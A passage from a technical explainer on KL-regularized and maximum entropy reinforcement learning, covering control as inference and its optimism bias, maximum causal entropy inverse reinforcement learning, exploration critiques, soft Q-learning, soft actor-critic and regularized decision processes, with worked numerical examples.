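Over many steps the agent needs the probability that everything from now on will be optimal. Let β(s,a) be that probability when the agent takes action a in state s, and let β(s) be the same probability before it has chosen an action. Both can be computed by working backwards from the last step:

β(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)/λ) Σ p(s'|s,a) β(s'), and β(s) = Σ Q(a|s) β(s,a).

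After the last step, β is 1. Graphical-model researchers call the β values messages, because each step's calculation needs only the values passed back from the next step. Bayes' rule then gives the policy as Q(a|s) β(s,a)/β(s). The policy doesn't depend on optimality at earlier steps, because the current state contains everything relevant about the past.

Suppose the commuter first chooses between driving and taking the train, with equal prior probability. The train saves half a minute, and driving leads to the usual choice of routes. With λ = 1 and exp(r) as a weight, the message from the train is exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65, and the message from the choice of routes is 0.90 + 0.09e + 0.01e³ ≈ 1.35. She therefore takes the train with probability 1.65/(1.65 + 1.35), about 55%, although the best route by car saves six times as much.

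The logarithms of the messages, multiplied by λ, are soft values. If V(s) = λ log β(s) and W(s,a) = λ log β(s,a), the second equation becomes the earlier formula for the soft value of a state. In a deterministic world the first equation becomes W(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'), the ordinary Bellman equation. When rewards depend only on the state, the message β(s) is Todorov's desirability z, and the linear Bellman equation is the rule for passing that message backward.

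In deterministic worlds, then, ordinary probabilistic inference yields the policy that maximizes reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the prior.

### Planning as though luck could be chosen

In a random world the first equation becomes

W(s,a) = r(s,a) + λ log E[exp(V(s')/λ)].

The correct soft Bellman equation has E[V(s')] in place of the last term. The exponential gives far more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones, so a single excellent outcome can dominate the value even if it is very unlikely.

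Consider a choice at λ = 1 between a sure reward of 2 and a gamble that gives a reward of 10 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing. The gamble's expected reward is 0.1, but its value under exact inference is log(0.01e¹⁰ + 0.99), or about 5.4. With equal prior probabilities for the two options, the agent gambles 97% of the time and receives an average reward of 0.16.

The probabilities are correct. With 10 subtracted from every reward, the gamble produces the event "optimal" with probability 0.010 and the sure reward with probability 0.0003, so an agent that wanted that event would be right to gamble. But the event is only a stand-in for reward, and the exponential makes a reward of 10 almost 3,000 times as likely to count as optimal as a reward of 2.

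Levine traces the fault to conditioning on optimality, which changes the probabilities of outcomes as well as those of actions. Given that the agent gambled and that the step was optimal, the gamble paid off with probability 99.6%. The value of 5.4 is the mean reward under these inferred odds, 9.96, minus their KL divergence from the true odds, 4.56. The agent plans as though it could change the odds, with the same penalty per nat as for changing its own behaviour. Todorov's agent can do this, but a gambler can't.

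Lowering the temperature λ makes the problem worse. The gamble's value under exact inference rises from 0.31 at λ = 5 to 9.5 at λ = 0.1. As λ approaches zero, the agent comes to plan for the best case rather than follow the ordinary optimal policy.

According to *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026), planners that condition on reaching a goal show the same bias, favouring trajectories in which chance events bring the goal about. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the optimism "an artifact of exact inference in the model, not a feature".

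### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's repair uses variational inference, a standard way to approximate an awkward distribution by the nearest member of a simpler family. He chooses the family of trajectory distributions that an agent could actually bring about:

q(τ) = p(s₁) Π π(a|s) p(s'|s,a).

Here τ is a trajectory, and the product runs over its steps. The first state and the dynamics keep their true probabilities, and only the policy π may vary. This is structured variational inference because the family of distributions keeps the step-by-step structure of the original model.

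The derivation starts with the probability that every step is optimal, written as an average under q:

log p(all O = 1) = log E_q[p(τ, all O = 1)/q(τ)] ≥ E_q[log p(τ, all O = 1) − log q(τ)].

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. On the right, the terms for the first state and the dynamics cancel, as they did in the chain rule. What remains, multiplied by λ, is

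E_q[Σ r(s,a)] − λ E_q[Σ KL(π(·|s)||Q(·|s))].

This objective is the expected reward minus the KL penalty, or, with a uniform prior, the expected reward plus entropy. Maximizing it gives the correct soft Bellman equation, without the optimism. The agent now values the gamble at 0.1, takes it 13% of the time and earns 1.75 on average.

In the example, the left side of the inequality is 4.74 and the best achievable right side is 1.45. The difference of 3.29 nats is the KL divergence between the best distribution the agent can bring about and the exact posterior, in which gambles turn out luckily. In most applications of variational inference, a large gap means a poor approximation, but here the designer wants it. The designer holds the dynamics fixed because the agent controls only its actions, not because Bayes' rule requires it. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) also stresses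 this constraint and applies the same repair by minimizing over the policy alone.

The penalty is a by-product of inference alone only in a deterministic environment, where it follows from exact conditioning. If the environment is stochastic, we must also impose a restriction for causal reasons.

### Maximum causal entropy and the inference of rewards

Ziebart built the restriction in from the start. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) considers an observer who wants to predict what a person will do next from records of their behaviour. The observer knows how the world works and has measured some average features of the behaviour, such as the distance driven on motorways. Many policies fit these averages. Under the principle of maximum entropy, proposed by Edwin Jaynes in 1957, the observer chooses the one with the highest entropy,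 because this choice adds the fewest assumptions to the data.

The appropriate entropy is causal entropy, the sum over steps of the entropy of each action given only the states the person has seen so far and their earlier actions. Ordinary conditional entropy would also condition on later states, as though a driver choosing a road already knew where the traffic jams would form.

Maximizing the entropy of the whole trajectory has a different defect, which is that it favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split this entropy into the causal entropy and the entropy of the environment's transitions. An action that leads to one of two states with equal probability would earn 0.69 nats from the second term merely for being unpredictable. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*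 (2018) calls this "bonus entropy", and causal entropy excludes it.

Maximizing causal entropy while matching the measured averages gives a Gibbs policy whose reward is a weighted sum of the features and whose reference is uniform. The policy uses the expected soft value of the next state, without the optimistic exponential. The resulting equations are Levine's repaired ones at λ = 1, although the derivation contains no optimality variables. Ziebart and his co-authors also prove that this policy gives an observer the smallest worst-case loss when an opponent may choose any behaviour that fits the averages. The loss here is minus the log of the probability the observer assigned to what happens. An observer who averages over future states in the optimistic way does not get this guarantee.

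The weights on the features are an estimate of what the person wants. Inferring them is called inverse reinforcement learning, and its main difficulty is that many different rewards explain the same behaviour. If every reward is zero, for example, every policy is optimal. Gleave and Toyer explain that matching the features is still useful because, if the true reward is a weighted sum of them, any policy with the same average features as the demonstrations earns the same expected reward, whatever the true weights are. To learn the weights, the observer repeatedly computes the policy for the current weights, compares its average features with those of the demonstrations, and raises the weight of any feature that the demonstrator shows more of.

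Softness helps most when the demonstrator makes mistakes, as people do. A model of a perfect agent gives zero probability to any suboptimal action, so a single mistake in the data can rule out the true reward. A soft model treats mistakes as unlikely but possible. Ziebart and colleagues tested this with a simulated helicopter. They generated five recordings of imperfect hovering, each 100 time steps long, and applied two methods to them: their own, maximum causal entropy, and maximum margin planning, an earlier method that looks for a cost function under which the demonstrations are optimal. No such function existed, and the earlier method's controller did badly. The maximum causal entropy controller did at least as well as the demonstrations on the true cost, which the theory guarantees for quadratic costs, and often did better.

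To fly the helicopter, they used the optimal controller for the inferred cost, without the entropy term. That term modeled the demonstrator's imperfections, which the controller did not need to reproduce.

The method has also worked on real behaviour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues used an earlier version in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to model drivers' route preferences and infer their destinations from partial trips. Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), evaluated route models on more than 100,000 miles of taxi data. Later variants learned rewards for simulated robots. Bayesian methods, which keep a distribution over possible rewards, represent the ambiguity better, but Gleave and Toyer report that they have worked only in fairly simple environments. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement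 Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends the entropy approach to very large populations of interacting agents.

### The exploration objection

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent knows how its environment works. An agent that has to learn this must explore, and Levine lists "a natural exploration strategy" among the benefits of the inference view. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, object that the posterior in this framework has little to do with what a learning agent should believe. The agent computes the soft policy from its current average estimate of each unknown reward and ignores its uncertainty about those estimates, so it has no reason to try an action in order to learn from it.

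Their test problem has N actions and one step per episode. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either always 2 or always −2, with equal probability, and trying it once reveals which. Every other action gives 0.999. If more than a few episodes remain, the agent should try action 2 immediately.

The soft agent uses average rewards, which are 0 for action 2 and about 1 for every other action. With 100 actions and a temperature of λ = 1, it tries action 2 about once in 270 episodes. At λ = 0.1, it does so about once in two million. Even at infinite temperature, where all actions are equally likely, it tries action 2 only once in 100 episodes on average.

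O'Donoghue and his co-authors measure performance by regret, the total reward lost compared with an agent that knew from the start which world it was in. One method they compare is Thompson sampling, an old and simple approach in which the agent draws one possible world at random from its beliefs and acts optimally for that world.

| Method | Average regret on the test problem |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 1.5 |
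| Thompson sampling | 2 |
| K-learning | at most 2.2 |
| Soft Q-learning, best temperature | grows in proportion to N |
| Soft Q-learning, typical temperature | grows exponentially |

K-learning is O'Donoghue's modification of soft Q-learning, the standard learning algorithm for the soft Bellman equation. He makes the probability of optimality depend on an action's true value, which is unknown, and averages over the agent's beliefs about that value. At λ = 1, the unknown action is then worth log(½e² + ½e⁻²), or about 1.33, which is more than any of the safe actions.

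This is the same optimistic formula that overvalued the gamble. Its optimism does harm when outcomes are random, because a gambler who wins once is no more likely to win the next time, but it helps when the agent doesn't know which actions are good, because an agent that finds a good action can repeat it forever. Levine's exact posterior is therefore too optimistic about chance, while the repaired version lacks optimism about what the agent doesn't yet know.

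The second test was DeepSea, a square grid in which the agent falls one row at each step and moves left or right. Moving right gives a small negative reward, and the only positive reward is in the bottom right corner, so the agent must go right every time to find it. The number of episodes soft Q-learning needed grew exponentially with the size of the grid, while Thompson sampling and K-learning performed well on large grids. The same pattern appeared when neural networks replaced tables.

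O'Donoghue and colleagues grant that algorithms from the inference framework are easy to implement and can perform extremely well where exploration is not the bottleneck. Their objection also does not apply to planning in a known world. But it refutes the idea that randomness derived from exp(reward) is a principled way to explore, because a soft agent explores by deviating at random, and long sequences of deviations in the right direction are very rare.

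### Putting ignorance into the model

*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) repairs the original approach in response to the objection, which O'Donoghue had helped to raise. It bases the inference on a different event, namely that the optimal policy visits a given state and takes a given action there. The probability of this event depends on the agent's beliefs about the world, so nobody has to invent it from the reward.

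They illustrate the difference with a chain of states. The last state gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the agent doesn't know which. At any state, it can leave the chain with zero reward or move right with a tiny negative reward. The optimal plan is either to leave at once or to go all the way to the end. An agent that separately computes the probability that moving right is optimal at each state gets one half every time, so at each state it leaves half the time. With 20 states, it needs about half a million episodes to reach the end. Soft Q-learning has the same problem. If the agent instead takes into account that an optimal policy would bring it to the second state only when the final reward is positive, it keeps going once it has started and reaches the end in two episodes on average.

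Computing these probabilities exactly is intractable, so they derive an approximation called VAPOR. Let d(s,a) be the probability that the agent visits state s and takes action a, r̄ the average estimated reward and σ the uncertainty of that estimate. VAPOR chooses d to maximize

Σ d(s,a) [r̄(s,a) + σ(s,a)²/(2λ(s,a)) − λ(s,a) log d(s,a)],

where each temperature λ(s,a) takes the value that makes the total smallest. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, and the third is an entropy term. The best temperature works out as σ/√(−2 log d). If the agent visits a pair 10% of the time, this gives 0.47 for σ = 1 and 0.047 for σ = 0.1. Each action in each state gets its own temperature, which vanishes as the agent learns.

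With S states, A actions and T total steps, regret grows no faster than √(SAT), apart from logarithmic factors, when the dynamics are known. When they are unknown, this bound is multiplied by the length of an episode. Both bounds assume, among other things, that the agent's prior beliefs about different rewards are independent, which can be a strong assumption. On DeepSea, VAPOR learned faster than Thompson sampling and K-learning as the grid grew. Since the exact optimization is too large for big problems, the team used a looser version with a neural network on 57 Atari games. It matched the peak score of an agent with a fixed entropy bonus in about two thirds as many frames.

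Others have added ignorance to the model in different ways. *EUBRL* (2025) introduces a variable for whether the agent is uncertain, so that uncertainty directs exploration when it is high and estimated rewards guide behavior when it is low. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) studies bandit problems (repeated choices among options) in which the payoffs drift over time. It keeps Levine's optimality variables but infers the hidden state of each option along with them. Exploration then follows from the posterior without a separate bonus. This suggests that the 2020 objection applies to leaving the unknowns out of the model, not to optimality variables themselves.

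*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) infers a whole deterministic policy instead of separate actions. The agent randomizes its actions only to the extent that several policies remain plausible, which is a form of Thompson sampling. In grid worlds, agents trained with soft actor-critic, a standard maximum entropy algorithm, raised entropy by moving towards the boundary, which made the goal harder to reach. The policy-inference agent avoided these moves.

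Active inference, a theory of behaviour associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, adds an explicit drive to reduce the agent's uncertainty. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* and *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* both criticise standard planning as inference for lacking this drive.

### Where the temperature and the prior come from

The inference view gives a good reason for the exponential. If only total reward matters, the probabilities of optimality must multiply where the rewards add, and exponentials are the only continuous functions that do this. But exp(r/λ) has this property for every λ, so the argument does not determine λ. Levine concedes that the choice of an exponential may at first seem "peculiar and arbitrary", and Tarbouriech and colleagues think it caught on because it was mathematically convenient.

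The arbitrariness of λ is easy to see if the agent pretends to observe optimality more than once. Three independent observations of O = 1 at λ = 1 have the same effect as one observation at λ = 1/3. They would send the commuter down the track almost every morning, although she has learned nothing new about the roads. In ordinary Bayesian inference a posterior narrows because evidence accumulates, whereas here it narrows because the modeller chose a smaller λ, which amounts to pretending there is more evidence.

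K-learning and VAPOR do give principled temperatures, because they derive them from the agent's real uncertainty about rewards. In the test problem, K-learning first sets λ to about 0.1 and tries the unknown action with probability 0.94. After one try, the agent has nothing left to learn and λ falls to zero. So the versions of the inference view that can justify a temperature do so only while the agent is uncertain about rewards.

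Bayes' rule requires a prior over actions but doesn't determine which one to use. Levine uses a uniform prior for simplicity, while researchers who describe the KL-penalized training of language models as Bayesian updating use the original model as the prior.

A wrong prior also misleads anyone who infers rewards. Suppose an observer knows only that the commuter saves 0.63 minutes on an average morning, and fits a reward proportional to the time saved. With her habits as the reference, the fitted reward is +1 per minute, which is correct. With a uniform reference, the fitted reward is about −0.6 per minute, because choosing routes at random would save more time, 1.33 minutes on average. The observer then concludes that she dislikes saving time. Both models reproduce her average exactly, so the observer cannot use that average to decide between them.

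## The penalty as an aid to learning: soft Q-learning, soft actor-critic and regularized policy optimization

The inference view leaves the choice of temperature and prior largely to the modeller. This matters less to engineers who only want an agent to learn well, because they can use whatever settings train best. Haarnoja and his colleagues adopted the soft equations to improve learning, claiming that entropy makes an agent explore more widely and train more stably. Unlike the price and inference readings, the learning-aid reading predicts that agents trained with the penalty should do better than agents trained without it.

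### The soft Bellman operator

An agent that doesn't know the best values can start with a guess and improve it repeatedly. Let W(s,a) be its current estimate of the value of action a in state s, and let γ be a discount factor below 1. The soft Bellman operator T turns this estimate into a new one:

(TW)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[λ log Σ Q(a'|s') exp(W(s',a')/λ)].

The expectation is over the next state s', and the sum is over the actions a' available in s'. The expression in square brackets is the soft value of s'. Most papers in this literature use an entropy bonus, so their formula has no Q(a'|s').

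*Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) gives a short proof that repeated use of this operator converges. Suppose two estimates differ by at most ε for every state and action. Adding ε to every action value in a state adds exactly ε to its soft value, so the two soft values also differ by at most ε. After discounting, the new estimates differ by at most γε. Such an operator is called a contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, and repeated application approaches that point from any starting guess. With γ = 0.9, 66 applications reduce the initial error by a factor of at least 1,000.

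The ordinary Bellman operator, which uses the highest action value instead of the soft value, contracts at the same rate as the soft operator, so this kind of convergence is not a reason to add the penalty.

The soft operator has an advantage when the estimates are noisy. Suppose two actions are equally good, but the estimates first put one of them 0.01 ahead and later 0.01 behind. An agent that always takes the action with the higher estimate switches completely. At λ = 0.1, the Gibbs policy only lowers the first action's probability from 52.5% to 47.5%.

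Using a soft value instead of the maximum also reduces overestimation. Suppose both actions are worth 0, and each estimate is independently wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is 0.5 on average, so a maximizing agent overestimates the value by 0.5 on average and passes the error back to earlier states. With a uniform reference and λ = 1, the average soft value is 0.22. A higher temperature would reduce the error further, but it would also make the agent less responsive to real differences between actions.

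### Soft policy iteration

Soft policy iteration starts with any policy and alternates between two steps. In the evaluation step, the agent computes the values of its current policy, counting both rewards and penalties. In the improvement step, it switches in every state to the Gibbs policy for those values.

The commuter chooses between driving and a train that saves half a minute, with equal prior probability on each and λ = 1. She starts with her habits, under which driving is worth 0.12 minutes. The improvement step raises her probability of taking the train to 59% and shifts her driving towards the faster roads. Driving is therefore worth 0.30 minutes in the next evaluation. Her probability of taking the train then falls to 55%, and further rounds change nothing.

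No round can make the policy worse. By the identity that gave the Gibbs policy G, any other policy P falls short of G by λ KL(P||G) in a given state. Switching to G therefore can't lower the value of that state, and any gain there also raises the value of the states that lead to it.

A robot that sets its joint torques has infinitely many actions, and its Gibbs policy can have almost any shape. In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) therefore limit the policy to a manageable family, such as Gaussian distributions, and choose the member with the lowest KL divergence from the Gibbs policy. The old policy belongs to the same family, so the new one is at least as close to the Gibbs policy as the old one, and the value still can't fall. They prove that the procedure converges to the best policy in the family if the number of actions is finite. *A KL-regularization Framework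 for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) extends the proof to non-uniform references, as long as the divergence from the reference stays bounded.

### Soft Q-learning

Exact policy iteration needs a table of all states and actions. Soft Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network that estimates W, and it learns from individual experiences. After seeing a reward r and a next state s', the agent moves its estimate W(s,a) towards r plus γ times the soft value of s'.

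Continuous actions raise two difficulties. The soft value becomes an integral over all actions, and the agent has to draw actions from a distribution of arbitrary shape. Haarnoja and colleagues (2017) estimate the integral from a sample of actions and train a second network to turn random noise into actions. This network's training rule, Stein variational gradient descent, pushes sampled actions towards higher values and away from each other. Without the repulsion, the samples would collapse onto a single best action, and the method would closely resemble deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains a deterministic policy and adds noise to it for exploration.

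DDPG was also the main algorithm they compared against in their experiments, all of which used simulated bodies. In one, a swimming snake earned reward for speed in either direction, plus a larger reward if it swam forward past a finish line. Every soft Q-learning run found the forward strategy, while 20% of the DDPG runs settled on swimming backward. In another, a four-legged robot had to reach a target through one of two passages that looked alike at first, but one was blocked. Every soft Q-learning run succeeded, compared with 60% of the DDPG runs.

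These tasks suit an entropy bonus because the reward makes several options look equally good at first, and the agent only has to avoid abandoning any of them too early. In O'Donoghue's DeepSea test, the agent gets no hint of the reward before reaching it, and soft Q-learning fails. Entropy seems to help an agent keep promising options open more than it helps the agent find hidden ones. Haarnoja and colleagues also added separate exploration noise to both methods, so soft Q-learning did not rely only on its own randomness to explore.

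They also tested whether a soft policy is a good starting point for new tasks. They first trained a four-legged robot to run, rewarding every direction equally. The soft policy ran in all directions, while the DDPG policy ran in a single arbitrary one. When the robot was placed in hallways, the soft policy adapted faster than DDPG could learn from scratch, and the pretrained DDPG policy was a poor starting point. In the hallways they lowered λ to 0.001 within 20 epochs, because these tasks required a nearly deterministic policy.

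### Soft actor-critic

Soft Q-learning works only as well as its sampling network imitates the Gibbs policy. Soft actor-critic (SAC) avoids this dependence by learning the values of its current policy. The policy network is called the actor, and the networks that estimate W are called critics. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes a version that also tunes its own temperature. One cycle of training goes as follows.

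1. The agent acts once and stores the state, action, reward and next state in a replay buffer, a large memory of past experience.
2. It draws a random batch from the buffer. For each next state s', it samples an action a' from its current policy and computes the target r + γ[min(W₁, W₂) − λ log π(a'|s')], where W₁ and W₂ are the two critics' estimates for s' and a'.
3. It moves both critics a little towards the target.
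4. It moves the actor a little towards the Gibbs policy for the critics' values.
5. It raises λ if the policy's average entropy is below a chosen target and lowers λ if it is above.

The replay buffer lets the agent learn from the same experience many times. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular alternative, needs fresh experience for nearly every update, and collecting it on a real robot is slow.

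The two critics counter overestimation. In the example with two worthless actions, if the agent has two independent estimates of each action and uses the lower one, the estimate for the higher-rated action averages −0.13 instead of +0.5. SAC could learn even a difficult humanoid task with one critic, but the second made training considerably faster.

The actor's update is the KL projection from soft policy iteration. Minimizing the divergence from the Gibbs policy is the same as maximizing

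E[W(s,a) − λ log π(a|s)],

because the normalizing constant Z doesn't depend on the actor. The computer writes each action as a function of the state and some random noise, so it can calculate how a small change in the actor would change W.

A Gaussian actor has only one peak, and the divergence in this projection heavily penalizes it for putting probability where the Gibbs policy has almost none. If two very different actions are equally good, the actor therefore tends to concentrate on one of them, so SAC loses some of the variety that soft Q-learning was designed to keep.

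The original SAC had a fixed temperature, and its performance depended strongly on the scale of the rewards. With small rewards, the policy stayed close to uniform and made little use of them. With large rewards, it learned quickly, then became almost deterministic and stopped improving. Adjusting the temperature λ to meet a target entropy removes most of the need to tune the reward scale. If every reward is multiplied by ten, λ settles at ten times its old value and the behaviour stays the same.

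Under this scheme the designer chooses how random the agent should be on average, and λ takes whatever value produces that average. The target entropy can be negative, because the entropy of a uniform choice from a continuous interval is the logarithm of the interval's width, which is negative for widths below 1. A common target is −1 nat for each dimension of the action, which corresponds to choosing uniformly from about 18% of the range between −1 and 1. Since the target applies to the average over states, the agent can act more randomly in some states than in others.

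### The results of 2018

In the original SAC experiments, Haarnoja and colleagues trained each method five times per task on a set of simulated robots. SAC did about as well as the other methods on the easier tasks and much better on the harder ones. DDPG made no progress on a four-legged robot or on either of two humanoids, one of which had 21 action dimensions. SAC learned all three considerably faster than PPO. In the follow-up paper, a real four-legged robot learned to walk using SAC, and a robotic hand learned to manipulate an object using camera images. At the time, these were among the best results for methods that learn without a model of the environment.

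It is harder to say how much of this success came from entropy, because SAC also used a replay buffer and two critics. Haarnoja and colleagues compared SAC with a deterministic variant that had no entropy bonus and explored by adding fixed noise. On the 21-dimensional humanoid, its results varied far more between runs than SAC's did. The comparison supports the claim that softness stabilizes training, but it can't separate the effects of the random policy and the entropy bonus, because the variant removed both.

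Another of their findings fits especially well with the view that the penalty is an aid to learning. Randomness had helped the agent learn its policy, but once training was over, the agent generally earned more reward by always taking the policy's mean action than by sampling from it.

### Soft Q-learning and policy gradients

Policy gradient methods, which include PPO, adjust the policy's parameters directly in the direction that raises expected reward. John Schulman, Xi Chen and Pieter Abbeel showed in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) that these methods differ little from Q-learning once both include an entropy term.

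The argument is short for a single decision. Any set of action values can be split into a soft value V and a policy:

W(a) = V + λ log π(a).

Soft Q-learning reduces the squared error ½(W(a) − r(a))², averaged over the actions the agent takes. Substitute the split form and differentiate with respect to the parameters, keeping the sampled actions fixed. Because the average of ∇log π under π is zero, the cross terms vanish, and the gradient is

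−λ ∇(E[r] + λH(π)) + (V − E[r − λ log π]) ∇V.

Reducing the error therefore moves the policy towards higher reward plus entropy through the first term, exactly as a policy gradient would. The second term corrects the estimate of the soft value, which policy gradient methods usually do with a separate network.

Schulman and his co-authors prove the same equality between average gradients for many steps. They also show that a slowed-down form of Q-learning matches the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of an update by how much it changes the policy's probabilities rather than its parameters. Experiments on Atari games indicated that the equivalence held under realistic conditions. *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q* (2017) uses a different argument to show that both methods reach the same optimal soft value if trained to completion.

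The gradients are equal only when the agent learns from actions sampled from its current policy. With a replay buffer, much of the data comes from older policies, so the two methods make different updates. A benefit of entropy in one family of algorithms therefore may not carry over to the other in practice, even though both have the same optimum.

### Regularized decision processes

If the penalty is only an aid to learning, it may not need to be a KL divergence. In 2019, Matthieu Geist and colleagues developed a general theory that allows other penalties. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) defines a regularized Markov decision process as one in which the agent maximizes reward minus Ω(π), where Ω can be any strongly convex function of the action probabilities in a state. Strongly convex means that the function curves upward at least as steeply as some fixed parabola. Strong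 convexity gives every state a single best policy, which changes gradually as the values change.

The regularized Bellman operator maximizes expected value minus the penalty Ω in each state. A policy's regularized value is its ordinary value with Ω(π) subtracted from the reward, so much of the standard theory still applies. Setting Ω to λ times the negative entropy gives maximum entropy reinforcement learning, and setting it to λ KL(π||Q) gives KL control.

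Other choices of Ω lead to different behaviour. Let Ω be λ/2 times the sum of the squared action probabilities. With λ = 3 and rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the commuter never takes the main road, takes the back street 17% of the time and the track 83%. Under an entropy bonus with λ = 1, she takes the track about as often but still uses the main road on 4% of mornings. An entropy bonus never rules out an action completely, because the slope of the entropy becomes infinite as the action's probability approaches zero.

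A squared penalty can therefore keep an agent from wasting time on hopeless actions, but it can also make the agent stop trying an action whose value it has underestimated. If we treat the penalty as an aid to learning, the KL divergence has no special status, and a designer can choose whichever penalty trains best. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) uses the general form to study agents that can't observe the full state.

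### Penalizing change from the previous policy

Many algorithms penalize divergence from the policy that the agent had one update earlier. At update k, the agent chooses π to maximize

E[W_k] − λ KL(π||π_k),

where W_k is its latest estimate of the action values. The solution is the Gibbs policy with π_k as the reference. This procedure is a form of mirror descent, an optimization method that measures the length of each step with a divergence suited to the problem. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) treats regularized learning as a convex optimization problem and describes several existing algorithms within that framework. Trust region policy optimization places a limit on the divergence per update instead of a price. PPO, its simpler successor, removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion in one update.

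Repeating the update shows how it handles noise. Each new policy multiplies the previous one by exp(W/λ), so after k updates

π_k(a|s) ∝ π_0(a|s) exp([W_0(s,a) + … + W_{k−1}(s,a)]/λ).

The policy depends on the sum of all past estimates, or equivalently on their average at a temperature of λ/k, so errors in different directions partly cancel. Nino Vieillard and colleagues studied this effect in *Leverage the Average* (2020).

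Suppose one action is better than another by 0.5, and each estimate of the difference has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. An agent that follows only its latest estimate picks the worse action 40% of the time, while one that follows the average of 100 estimates does so only 0.6% of the time. An entropy bonus with a uniform reference softens the agent's response to the latest estimate, but the policy still depends on that estimate alone. If a designer combines an entropy bonus of temperature τ with a KL penalty of weight λ toward the previous policy, each update multiplies the influence of older estimates by λ/(λ + τ), so the policy follows an average that favours recent estimates.

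Averaging can slow learning, because the older estimates describe the values of older and usually worse policies. It also does not remove an error that is the same in every estimate, such as a mistake in the reward.

The penalty also doesn't keep the agent near its initial policy, because the reference moves with the agent. Suppose the commuter updates her policy three times with λ = 1, each time using her latest policy as the reference.

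| Policy | Main road | Back street | Track | KL from previous policy | KL from habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | – | 0 |
| After 1 update | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After 2 updates | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 2.84 |
| After 3 updates | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 4.35 |

Each update has a KL divergence of at most 0.85 nats from the previous policy, and the three divergences sum to 1.41. But her final policy is 4.35 nats from habit, the same as if she had kept habit as her reference and lowered λ to 1/3. KL divergences along a path don't have to add up to the divergence between its ends. With a fixed reference and λ = 1, she would have stayed at the policy in the second row no matter how many times she updated. A penalty on change from the previous policy therefore controls how fast an agent's policy changes, but doesn't limit how far it can eventually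 get from the original behaviour.

### Does entropy make the objective easier to climb?

Researchers often say that entropy helps by encouraging exploration. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, looked for another explanation. Policy gradient methods estimate the slope of an objective function and move uphill. Entropy can help either by making the slope estimates less noisy or by changing the shape of the objective function.

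To separate the two, they used a 5 × 5 grid in which they could calculate the slope exactly, with the best reward in one corner and a smaller one in another. Since the slope had no noise and the agent didn't need to sample actions to discover anything, any failure had to come from the shape of the objective. About 25% of starting points led to the worse solution, but none did when they added an entropy bonus and gradually reduced it during training.

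They then examined the objective around the solutions. Without entropy, the objective was flat around the worse solution, and a sharp valley separated that solution from the better one. With entropy, the objective increased in many directions from the worse solution, and a smoother path replaced the valley along a straight line between the two.

To see why randomness has this effect, suppose an agent chooses a number and earns a reward only if the number is between 1.5 and 2.5. If it always chooses 0, small changes to its choice don't change the reward, so it has no gradient to follow. If it instead draws numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 1, about 6% of them earn the reward, and moving the mean upward raises that share. With σ = 0.1, the share is practically zero.

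For larger tasks, Ahmed and colleagues trained the simulated robots Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah using Gaussian policies with a fixed σ, which controls the entropy because a Gaussian's entropy depends only on its spread. They evaluated the final policies without randomness. On Hopper and Walker2d, policies trained with larger σ ended with 2 to 8 times the reward of those trained with σ = 0.1. The best learning rate, which determines the length of each step, was 10 times as large at σ = 1 as at σ = 0.1. The objective's curvature in Hopper also fluctuated less with more randomness, which helps explain why longer steps were safe.

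On HalfCheetah, however, all values of σ led to similar final rewards, and randomness hardly changed the shape of the objective. Ahmed and colleagues note that they would have reached a different conclusion if they had tested only the other two robots. They also caution that the comparison has limited statistical power, with only five runs per setting. Because they varied σ by hand, the robot experiments support training with a random policy but don't test the future entropy rewards that SAC adds to its value estimates. The grid experiment does include an entropy reward, but its task is far simpler.

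### When entropy rewards the wrong states

The strongest criticism concerns those future rewards. In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) argue that these rewards can draw an agent away from tasks that require precision. In their simplest example, the agent makes two decisions, each time choosing an action between −1 and 1. At the start, any negative action leads to a good state and any other action to a bad one. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn a reward of 1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1.

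An agent that maximizes reward goes to the good state and acts precisely. With λ = 1, an agent that also values entropy compares

log(0.2e + 1.8e⁻²⁰) ≈ −0.61 for the good state with log(2e⁻¹) ≈ −0.31 for the bad one.

After discounting by 0.99, these become −0.603 and −0.304, so the bad state looks better. It earns 2 units less reward, but it lets the agent choose from a range ten times as wide, which is worth log 10, or 2.3 nats. More training wouldn't help, because the agent has correctly solved the problem it was given.

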